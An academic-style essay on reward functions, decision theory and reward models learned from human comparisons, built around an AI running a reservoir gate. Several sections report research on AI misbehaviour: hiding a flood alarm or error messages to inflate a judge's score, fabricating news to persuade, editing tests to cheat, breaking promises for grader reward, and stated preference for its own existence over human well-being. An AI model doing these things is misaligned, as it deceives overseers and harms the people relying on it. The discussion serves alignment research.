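u(h) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is the discount factor. The reward at one step is therefore only part of an outcome's utility.

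How good it is to have a full reservoir tonight also depends on what happens later. Reinforcement learning measures this with *value functions*, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define as expectations. V(s) is the expected total reward from environment state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the learner first does a. If the policy chooses a with probability π(a | s), then

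V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

This is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of "the environment is in state s", split by the AI's next action. Suppose that when the reservoir is full, the AI opens the gate with probability 0.75, for an expected total reward of 8, and otherwise keeps it closed, for an expected total of 4. A full reservoir then has a value of 7. If the AI learns to open the gate every time, the value rises to 8, although no reward has changed. A designer who rewards a full reservoir with 7 has mistaken a desirability for a final utility, and the number will be out of date when the AI's policy or the weather changes.

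The formula uses probabilities for the learner's own acts, which Spohn and Levi would leave out. The learner needs these probabilities to evaluate a policy, but it can choose between two acts just by comparing their Q values. If the environment state omits something that influenced past acts, the learner may misjudge the acts by relying on those values. For example, an AI that estimated Q from the log of 2,000 nights, with the storm warnings left out, would make the evidential mistake of closing the gate to get light rain.

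### A goal that no step reward can express

Suppose the farmers want the gate open on exactly one night each weekend and don't mind which. The environment state is the day of the week. On Saturday the reward is *a* for opening the gate and *b* for keeping it closed, and on Sunday it is *c* for opening it and *d* for keeping it closed.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open on Saturday only | Yes | a + d |
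| Open on Sunday only | Yes | b + c |
| Open on both nights | No | a + c |
| Closed on both nights | No | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor wherever they appear.

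Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of *trajectories*, which are sequences of environment states and acts. For each, they prove that there are tasks that no reward on environment states, acts or transitions can express. The weekend example shows this for all three, since each policy in it leads to a single trajectory.

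If the farmers also accept an open gate on both nights, a reward can put all three acceptable policies above the fourth, for instance by giving 1 for each night the gate is open. The AI would then open the gate on both nights, although the farmers don't prefer that to opening it on just one. The reward can't make the three policies equally good without making the fourth as good as them.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all their settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more. A fast algorithm can find a reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists. But some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all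 of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the AI will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

The weekend problem disappears if Sunday's environment state includes whether the gate was open on Saturday. The designer can then give a reward of 1 on Sunday for doing the opposite of what was done on Saturday. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express an ordering of this kind, and so can linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the gate is eventually open". But every formalism has limitations. In a deterministic environment, temporal logic only sorts policies into those that satisfy a formula and those that don't, so it can't give three policies three different ranks.

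### When preferences over histories reduce to rewards

Any utility over histories can be turned into a reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for the latest step is then the amount by which that step changes the utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward on the latest step alone is enough only if the agent's preferences between lotteries over finite histories satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and *continuity*, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B.

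The fifth axiom concerns the effect of adding the same step t to the start of two histories. If one history was better than the other by some amount, it must now be better by γ(t) times that amount, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The farmers' weekend rule breaks the fifth axiom. They want the gate closed on Sunday if it was open on Saturday, and open on Sunday if it was closed on Saturday. One of these Saturday outcomes must therefore reverse the farmers' preference about Sunday, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do that.

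Other goals violate independence. Suppose the AI must save as much water as possible while keeping the chance of a flood at or below 1%. Plan A saves 5 units with a 0.5% chance of a flood, and plan B saves 9 with a 2% chance, so only A is allowed. Now suppose each plan is combined with a third plan that saves nothing and never causes a flood, and a coin toss decides which of the two the AI follows. The chance of a flood falls to 0.25% for the combination with A and 1% for the one with B. Both are now allowed, and the one with B is better because it saves more water on average. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with limits like this don't always fit their axioms.

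Their theorem also covers cases where the designer observes more than the AI. An inspector could look at the fields and send the AI a number, so the reward would depend on the fields even if the AI sees only the gauge. The AI would still receive that number as an observation, so the delusion box remains a problem if the AI can interfere with the signal.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a single reward rules out goals that can't be compared or have no common measure. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity to allow for an outcome so bad that even a tiny chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Savage's P6 excludes such outcomes. The reward then has to be a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent uses the second only to break ties on the first. If preventing a flood in the village has absolute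 priority, an AI that estimates the flood's probability to many decimal places will rarely find a tie, so the harvest will hardly ever influence its choices.

Two recent extensions let an agent's objective depend more on the past. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total to the environment state, which suits goals such as keeping the month's water releases within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for agents whose attitudes to risk and delay depend on everything that has happened so far. One axiom requires the agent's current preferences to agree with those it will have once it knows the next state.

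### Rewards that behavior can't distinguish

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward functions to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different reward functions can express the same preferences, just as different sentences can have the same meaning. This complicates *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior.

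The simplest ambiguity is scale, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A less obvious one is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the environment state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a full reservoir and 0 for an empty one. Filling the reservoir then adds 9 to the reward, keeping it full subtracts 1 per step, and emptying it subtracts 10. If the AI fills the reservoir and empties it one step later, discounting reduces the penalty of 10 to 9, which cancels the bonus for filling it. If the AI keeps the reservoir full forever, the discounted penalties also add up to 9. Every history that starts with an empty reservoir has the same total as before, though an observer who inferred the shaped reward might think that the AI wanted a full one.

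Skalse and colleagues catalogue these ambiguities for several kinds of evidence. Watching an agent doesn't reveal its rewards for transitions it can never reach. It also doesn't show how the reward for an act depends on the result, because only the average matters. Suppose a closed gate leads to a spill 10% of the time. All three of these rewards have an average of 0:

| Reward for a spill | Reward for no spill | Average at 10% | Average at 50% |
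|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

An AI that learned the third reward from the gate's operator would make the same choices he does. But if heavier storms raised the chance of a spill to 50%, the AI would start to prefer spills. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every act whose effects change, so the ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same.

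Observing the same agent in several environments would help determine its reward, as would asking it to compare a spill with no spill. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between parts of trajectories can determine the reward for every possible transition if people make mistakes more often when two options are close in value. The frequency of mistakes then reveals how far apart the options are in value, which perfect answers would not. This result assumes unlimited data and an exact model of the mistakes.

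### When beliefs are unknown too

Suppose the operator opens the gate in heavy rain. He may want dry fields and know that an open gate protects them, or he may want flooded fields and wrongly think that the relief channel empties onto them. His behavior is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether he prefers dry fields to flooded ones. This ambiguity goes further than the one in Bolker's theorem, where probabilities and utilities can trade off against each other but the agent's ranking stays fixed.

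Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. False beliefs, biases and forgetfulness are all part of the planner. They prove that any reward fits any policy if the planner is unknown. Three explanations of the operator's behavior are always available:

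- He is indifferent to everything, and his planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
- He is rational, and the only thing he values is doing exactly what he does.
- He is perfectly irrational, always picks the worst act, and hates doing exactly what he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude these three explanations by choosing the simplest one, because all three are about as short as a description of the policy itself, and a realistic account of human biases would be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another explanation of similar length. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since the length of a description depends on the language used, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

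Observing more behavior, even in many different environments, doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. One such assumption could be that the operator knows where the relief channel leads. If true, this rules out the explanation that he wants a flood because of a false belief.

### Histories that end

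A total over a history also depends on the history's length. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and maximizes its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a general utility function over histories, which is difficult because some of the programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

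The missing probability could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the designer has to assign utilities to histories that stop. If it instead represents ignorance about how the history continues, Wyeth and Hutter judge each policy by the worst possible continuation.

In the example, act 1 always earns a reward of 1. Act 2 earns 2, but half the time the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total. The table also shows the effect of subtracting 3 from every reward.

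| | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death, with 3 subtracted | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, with 3 subtracted | −2 | −5/3 |

If the missing probability means death, the agent gets zero reward afterwards, and act 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, and act 2 is better. The two interpretations give the same result when the lowest possible reward is 0.

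Subtracting 3 makes every reward negative, so death becomes an improvement and the agent switches to act 2. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the agent's preferences if all histories are equally long, but when histories can end, it changes how strongly the agent prefers to continue. Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 3 leaves the preference unchanged. However, Wyeth and Hutter don't think this interpretation is clearly right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

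Some utilities over histories have no best policy. Suppose an agent gets an undiscounted utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and 0 if it never does. It should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, meaning that as a history gets longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations get closer and closer together. Demski's button also fails this condition, even though pressing it immediately is a best policy.

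## What a reward model learned from human comparisons represents

Nobody knows how to write down a reward for good advice the way a designer can for a water level, so developers of language models often learn the reward from comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another AI following written instructions, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict the judge's choices by giving each response a number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model further, so that it writes responses that get high numbers.

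### From choices to numbers

The usual assumption is that judges make mistakes, and make them more often when two responses are close in value. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

This probability is the *logistic* function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If judges prefer one response to another 77 times out of 100, the best fit is a difference of about 1.2. The unit of reward depends on how often judges make mistakes, so a more careful judge with the same values would produce larger differences.

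The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Rewards of 5.2 and 4 for two answers to a question about the gate predict the same choices as 105.2 and 104, and the developers could add 100 to the rewards for that prompt alone without changing any prediction. The judge's choices therefore don't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. This does no harm if the AI only chooses how to answer. But in a long conversation its answers also influence what the user asks next, so it could gain reward by steering the user towards prompts whose rewards happen to include a large added constant.

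The reward model takes text as input, so it gives the same score to two identically worded responses to the same prompt, whatever happens after somebody acts on them.

### The judge's beliefs are part of the number

Suppose a judge has the values from the gate's original table and thinks there is a 60% chance of heavy rain tonight. One response advises the operators to open the gate and the other to close it. She expects opening to be worth 5.2 and closing 4, so she picks "open" about 77% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of 1.2 between the two responses.

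Now suppose the true chance of heavy rain is 30%. Opening is then worth 4.6 and closing 7, but the reward model still scores "open" 1.2 higher than "close". The judge's forecast was wrong, though her values were fine. An AI trained on these scores has a reason to advise opening the gate even if its own forecast is better than hers, because her forecast is built into the scores and the reward model has no separate input for a different one.

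The learned number is therefore closer to a desirability than to a utility over outcomes. It measures how well the judge expects things to go if the operators get this advice. Evidential and causal decision theory give the same number here, because she learns nothing about the rain from the advice. Savage's utilities for the four results would have stayed the same when the forecast changed.

Putting the forecast in the prompt helps. If some prompts mention a 60% chance of rain and others 30%, and the judge believes them, the reward model can learn that she favors "open" by 1.2 in the first case and "close" by 2.4 in the second. But the reward model can't correct how she forms beliefs from the text. If she ignores forecasts from a certain weather service, it will learn to ignore them too.

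A response can also change her beliefs. Suppose the response "Close the gate, because the storm is turning away" persuades her that the chance of heavy rain is only 30%. She now picks it over "open" about 92% of the time. If the AI invented the news and the true chance is still 60%, the response earns the same reward, even though closing is worth only 4.

Pooling several judges adds another distortion. If half of them believe the 60% forecast and half believe the 30% one, they choose "open" about 43% of the time overall, and the fitted difference is 0.3 in favor of "close". The judges share the same values and each has a clear preference, but the reward model gives the two responses nearly equal rewards.

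### When judges see the results

The argument is weaker when judges compare things that have already happened. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study judges who compare short stretches of behavior, such as a few moves in a game of chess. Someone who only cares about winning will usually prefer the stretch in which her side captures the queen, because she expects it to lead to a win. They point out that in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the learned rewards similarly reflected rewards expected later.

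Their model gives a stretch of behavior the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

where the r terms are the rewards during the stretch and V is what the judge expects to follow from its last state. Developers who leave out V can get the rewards backwards. Suppose two acts in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5. The first leads to a state from which the judge expects 1 more, and the second to a state from which she expects −1. She scores the stretches at 1 and −0.5. If the developers show her this pair often enough, a fit without V will conclude that the first act has the higher reward.

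Marklund and Van Roy prove that fitting r and V together recovers a reward that ranks futures as the judge does, even if her expectations are wrong. They tested this with two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she also liked to see it in the other corners. With about 15,000 comparisons of short paths, the fit recovered nearly the same reward from both judges. Learning was faster when the two paths in a comparison ended on the same square, because V then cancels.

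The proof assumes that the judge sees the states, that a reward on states and acts can express her goals, and that the long-run future she imagines does not depend on the starting point. The proof is of little use for the gate advice, because the text ends before the rain begins. Nearly all of the judge's score is V, and r perhaps covers only the politeness of the wording.

Suppose the judge instead compares records of past nights. In heavy rain, she scores an open gate 6 above a closed one, and in light rain, 6 below. A designer can combine these differences with any forecast. If the chance of heavy rain is 60%, the advantage of opening is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, and if it is 30%, the advantage is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 6 = −2.4, both of which are correct. The unknown constant for each kind of weather doesn't matter, because the gate doesn't affect the weather. But the judge must be equally prone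 to mistakes in both kinds of weather, because her rate of mistakes sets the unit in which the differences are measured.

Records of results therefore bring the reward model much closer to Savage's utilities. The scores still depend partly on the judge's beliefs, because a judge who gives flooded crops a low score is guessing whether the insurer will pay. For a few tasks, such as writing a program that has to produce a given output, the result may be all that anyone cares about.

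### Judges who see only part of what happened

A record can also leave things out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a judge who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the value she expects. The developers fit the reward as if she had seen everything. If the course of events fully determines what she observes, the resulting AI maximizes how good its behavior looks to her.

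For example, suppose an alarm alerts the judge when the fields flood, but the AI can switch it off, which delays help for the farmers. The AI can also send a drone to photograph the fields, which lowers utility by 1. If the judge gets neither an alarm nor photos, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the fields are dry and a 20% chance that the AI has hidden a flood.

| What happened | True value | Judge's score |
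|---|---|---|
| Dry fields, no photos | 10 | 8 |
| Dry fields, photos | 9 | 9 |
| Flood, alarm sounds | 2 | 2 |
| Flood, alarm switched off | 0 | 8 |

An AI trained on the judge's scores switches off the alarm when there is a flood. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the AI improves its score by making the judge overestimate what it achieved. On dry nights it sends the drone, which is *overjustification*, because it gives up some true value to correct the judge's underestimate. They prove that an AI that is optimal for the judge's scores but not for the true values must show at least one of these faults compared with any AI that is optimal for the true values but not for the scores. The problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the AI behaves and drew ideal conclusions from it, since she would then realize that silence means a flood.

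The same problems affect direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Knowing the judge's beliefs is not always enough to recover her values. Her score of 8 for silence is 0.8 times the value of a dry night without photos plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden flood. Values of 10 and 0 fit this score, but so do 5 and 20, and an AI trained on the second pair would try to hide floods. To rule out the second pair, the developers need to know something else, for instance that flying the drone reduces the value by exactly 1. Lang and colleagues give a general description of this ambiguity. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

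In experiments by Lang and colleagues, an AI installs software and a simulated judge reads the log. The AI can hide error messages, or fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work. Standard training led to the wrong behavior in all four cases they report. Training that took the judge's beliefs into account led to the best behavior in three of them, though they attribute one of the three to luck because the judge's choices had left the values ambiguous. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. Unlike any real person, the simulated judge assigns a probability to every complete course of events and averages over them.

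### Modeling the judge's concepts

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these complete courses of events with a short list of features that the judge cares about. The true value of what happened is a weighted sum of its features. The judge's score uses the same weights but applies them to the features she *believes* are present. They mention an early experiment in which judges watching a video thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew what the judges believed could infer from their positive feedback that they value grasping.

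The approach also covers judges who see everything but misunderstand it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a judge reads all of an AI's code but misses a security flaw. Suppose she gives the program a score of 5 for being valid code. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward that favors flaws fits her feedback perfectly. But if she notices a flaw in another valid program and gives that one −3, the weight of a flaw must be −8, so the true value of the first program is also −3. We can make this correction as long as we know which flaw she noticed and which she missed.

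More generally, they prove that the judge's scores determine the true values if the features of everything that could happen are weighted sums of features she believes she has seen. Prior knowledge can make up for missing data. In another example, a child rates stories. Four ratings are needed, but three are enough if we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

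All this assumes that the developers know the judge's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the developers can use a richer model instead if some linear translation turns its features into the judge's, for both her beliefs and the facts, and if her feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model. The developers don't have to find the translation, which avoids part of Wentworth's pointers problem.

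Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI as the richer set of features. A second version of the AI, perhaps from earlier in its training, would have to misunderstand things the same way the judge does. The developers would fit the weights on the second version and then apply them to the first. Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they describe imitating human misunderstandings as the most speculative part.

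### What the trained system pursues

Even a perfect reward model is only a tool for training. The trained language model may pursue what the judge wanted, a high score, or something else that correlated with high scores. Its behavior is the same in each case as long as these coincide.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separate two of the possibilities by changing what a model believes. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model.

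Two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If both copies follow the grader, they will write in opposite styles. The grader and the users had to disagree, because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

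The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, at four stages of its training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

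In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
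| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it saw any of the documents. The largest effect was therefore that the model became honest when it believed honesty was rewarded, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks on which the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose after this training from 33 percentage points to 86 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

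This is good evidence that training on scores can produce a system that ranks "the grader approves" above what its developers want. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The grader in the documents is an automatic code checker, not a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The test also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

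### Preferences that language models state

We can also ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt called them observations about the world and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each description:

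P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It plays the same role as the logistic function in a reward model, but some descriptions can have noisier values than others.

Larger models had more definite and consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with 25% for a model that chose by tossing coins. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and report some alarming values, including cases where a model put its own existence above human well-being. They stress that a reward model used in training is different from the values of the trained model.

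The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers follow an order, but it is less clear whether that order affects anything else. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, such rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of a model's work.

The descriptions are also propositions, so the ranking mixes beliefs with values, just as a judge's comparisons do. "AIs gain the legal right to own property" could come true through careful legislation or in the middle of a political crisis. Suppose two models assign a value of 5 to the first case and −5 to the second. If one model assigns legislation a probability of 80%, given that AIs gain the right, the proposition has a value of 3 for that model. If the other assigns 30%, the value is −2. If both assign a pet parrot a value of 1, the first model ranks the property description higher and the second ranks the parrot higher, even though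 they have the same values. The question in the prompt encourages this mixing because it is about the state of the world that each observation implies.

Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. The retraining could have changed the model's values, its beliefs about the effects of various policies, or only its answers to this kind of question. More detailed descriptions would leave less room for differences in belief. Asking the model how likely it thinks each possibility is, as Joyce's theorem requires, would also help.

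### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the whole preference-based approach and criticize four assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents must maximize expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

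Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that some values have no common measure. Suppose a judge picks "save the wetland" over "save the orchard" half the time. The reward model gives both the same number, as if she were indifferent. But if we add a small benefit to the orchard and she still picks it only half the time, she can't compare the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such values by ranges or by several separate numbers, much as Bradley uses a set of permissible functions. A defender of reward models can reply that the AI still has to do something with the water, and that whatever rule it uses when the ranges overlap will settle the comparison. That is true, but an AI that kept the ranges could notice the overlap and ask somebody before acting.

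They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from concepts such as cruelty or fairness. We can't tell from a low score whether the judge found a response false, rude or dangerous, and the difference would matter in a new situation. Lang and Forré's features partly meet this objection, because each concern gets its own weight. But in their model, enough of one feature can still make up for any amount of another.

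The most fundamental objection is that expected utility theory does not tell us which preferences are acceptable. A farmer who enjoys seeing his neighbor's fields flooded can satisfy every axiom of Savage or Bolker. Neither framework was meant to exclude him, so a designer who uses one must get moral limits elsewhere.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI with standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected negotiates. The gate's AI might have to treat both banks of the river alike and warn the village before releasing water. The farmers and the villagers could agree on these rules even if they want different things from the reservoir. The AI would also depend less on what people happen to want at the moment.

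Developers could train for such standards using the same method, by asking judges which response better follows the rules for a public adviser instead of which one they prefer. The reward would then measure how well the judge thinks a response meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods mix up these two kinds of judgment, so changing the question would answer part of their criticism. The reward would still depend on the judge's beliefs, because her view of whether a warning was adequate depends on what she thinks the villagers already knew.

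Several settings of the gate may meet every standard and still give very different harvests, so someone has to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and ranking these settings may be such a task.

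## Values that depend on concepts not yet formed

People who set standards for the gate can only rank results they have thought of. The designers described one result as "light rain runs to waste down the channel". Suppose an ecologist later tells them that this water feeds a wetland that filters the valley's groundwater and gives rare birds a place to nest. If the gate stays closed in light rain while the groundwater is low, the wetland dies. The designers had seen the marshy ground, but they had no concept of its ecological value, so their objective gives it no weight.

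*Awareness growth* means coming to consider possibilities or distinctions that one's earlier model lacked. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could include it in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Early industrialists had limited awareness in this sense because they lacked the idea of a global greenhouse effect. Someone who forgets to think about her health when choosing a career also has limited awareness.

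Awareness grows in two main ways. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a woman going to the cinema expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If she realizes that the language could be easy or difficult, each of her possibilities splits in two, which is *refinement*. If she realizes that the film could be a drama, she adds a possibility outside her old model, which is *expansion*. Becoming aware of the wetland refines "light rain leaves the fields dry and the reservoir full", because the wetland may or may not survive. Adding snow would be an expansion for designers who had only thought of rain. Unlike a change in basic physical theory, these discoveries don't make the old descriptions meaningless.

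### Adding an outcome to Savage's framework

With two states and four outcomes, Savage's agent has 16 acts to rank. Adding a fifth outcome, "light rain leaves the fields dry and the wetland dies", raises this to 25. The kind of rain also no longer determines the outcome of closing the gate, so the designers have to split light rain into two states. With three states and five outcomes, there are 125 acts. Savage's axioms apply to each ranking separately, so an agent could reverse its preferences among the original 16 acts when the new outcome is added, and both rankings could still satisfy every axiom.

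In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) add axioms that connect the old ranking to the new one. They also construct the states instead of taking them as given. A state is a function that assigns an outcome to each available act, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the four original states splits in two, one for each outcome the new act could have.

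The gate has two settings and four outcomes, which give 16 states, but the AI considers only two of them possible. In one, opening damages the channel and closing floods the crops, as happens in heavy rain. In the other, opening wastes water and closing leaves the fields dry and the reservoir full. The fifth outcome raises the number of states to 25. In one of the nine new states, opening wastes water and closing kills the wetland.

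One of the new axioms, *invariant risk preferences*, requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before. Another, *awareness consistency*, requires the agent to rank two acts by its old preferences if their outcomes differ only in old states. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, these imply that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same. Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism*. The old states lose probability in proportion when new states appear, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning the remaining states gain probability in proportion when evidence rules others out.

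Suppose heavy rain had a probability of 0.4 and light rain 0.6, so that closing the gate had an expected utility of 6 and opening it 4.8. The designers now give the new state a probability of 0.2 and the death of the wetland a utility of 2. This reduces the probability of heavy rain to 0.32 and of light rain to 0.48. The expected utility of closing is then 0.48 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 and that of opening is 0.32 × 6 + 0.68 × 4 = 4.64, so the AI still closes the gate.

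The theory doesn't determine the probability of 0.2 or the utility of 2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that it doesn't predict the probability of new events, and reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't predict an agent's initial probabilities either. The old outcomes keep their utilities, but the designers could have given the wetland's death any utility.

Keeping the old utilities can also be a mistake. When the groundwater is low, water from an open gate saves the wetland, so the designers may want to raise the utility of 4 assigned to water that "runs to waste". Invariant risk preferences rules this out, so they would have to add a sixth outcome, "light rain feeds the wetland", and use it in the new state instead. If they found that the water never runs to waste, they would also have to discard an old state, which a generalization by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allows.

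Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when someone discovers a link between a familiar act and a familiar outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. If the doctors gave this link a probability of zero, ordinary Bayesian updating could never raise it. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old states again all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the newly possible ones.

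### When the old ratios should change

The wetland is at risk only in light rain. When the designers applied reverse Bayesianism, the probability of light rain therefore rose from 0.6 to 0.68, although the ecologist had told them nothing about the weather. If they instead keep their forecast of 0.6, the three states have probabilities of 0.4 for heavy rain, 0.4 for light rain with a safe wetland and 0.2 for light rain with a wetland at risk. Opening the gate is then worth 4.8 and closing it 4.4, so the AI should open it.

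In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. In one of her examples, you are about to see someone toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realize that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at 0.5, so only the lion should lose probability.

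In the other example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. This time it seems natural to lower the probabilities of Bob and the landlord equally, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, sensible probabilities might be:

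| | Heads or landlord | Lion or Bob | Stonehenge or other tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

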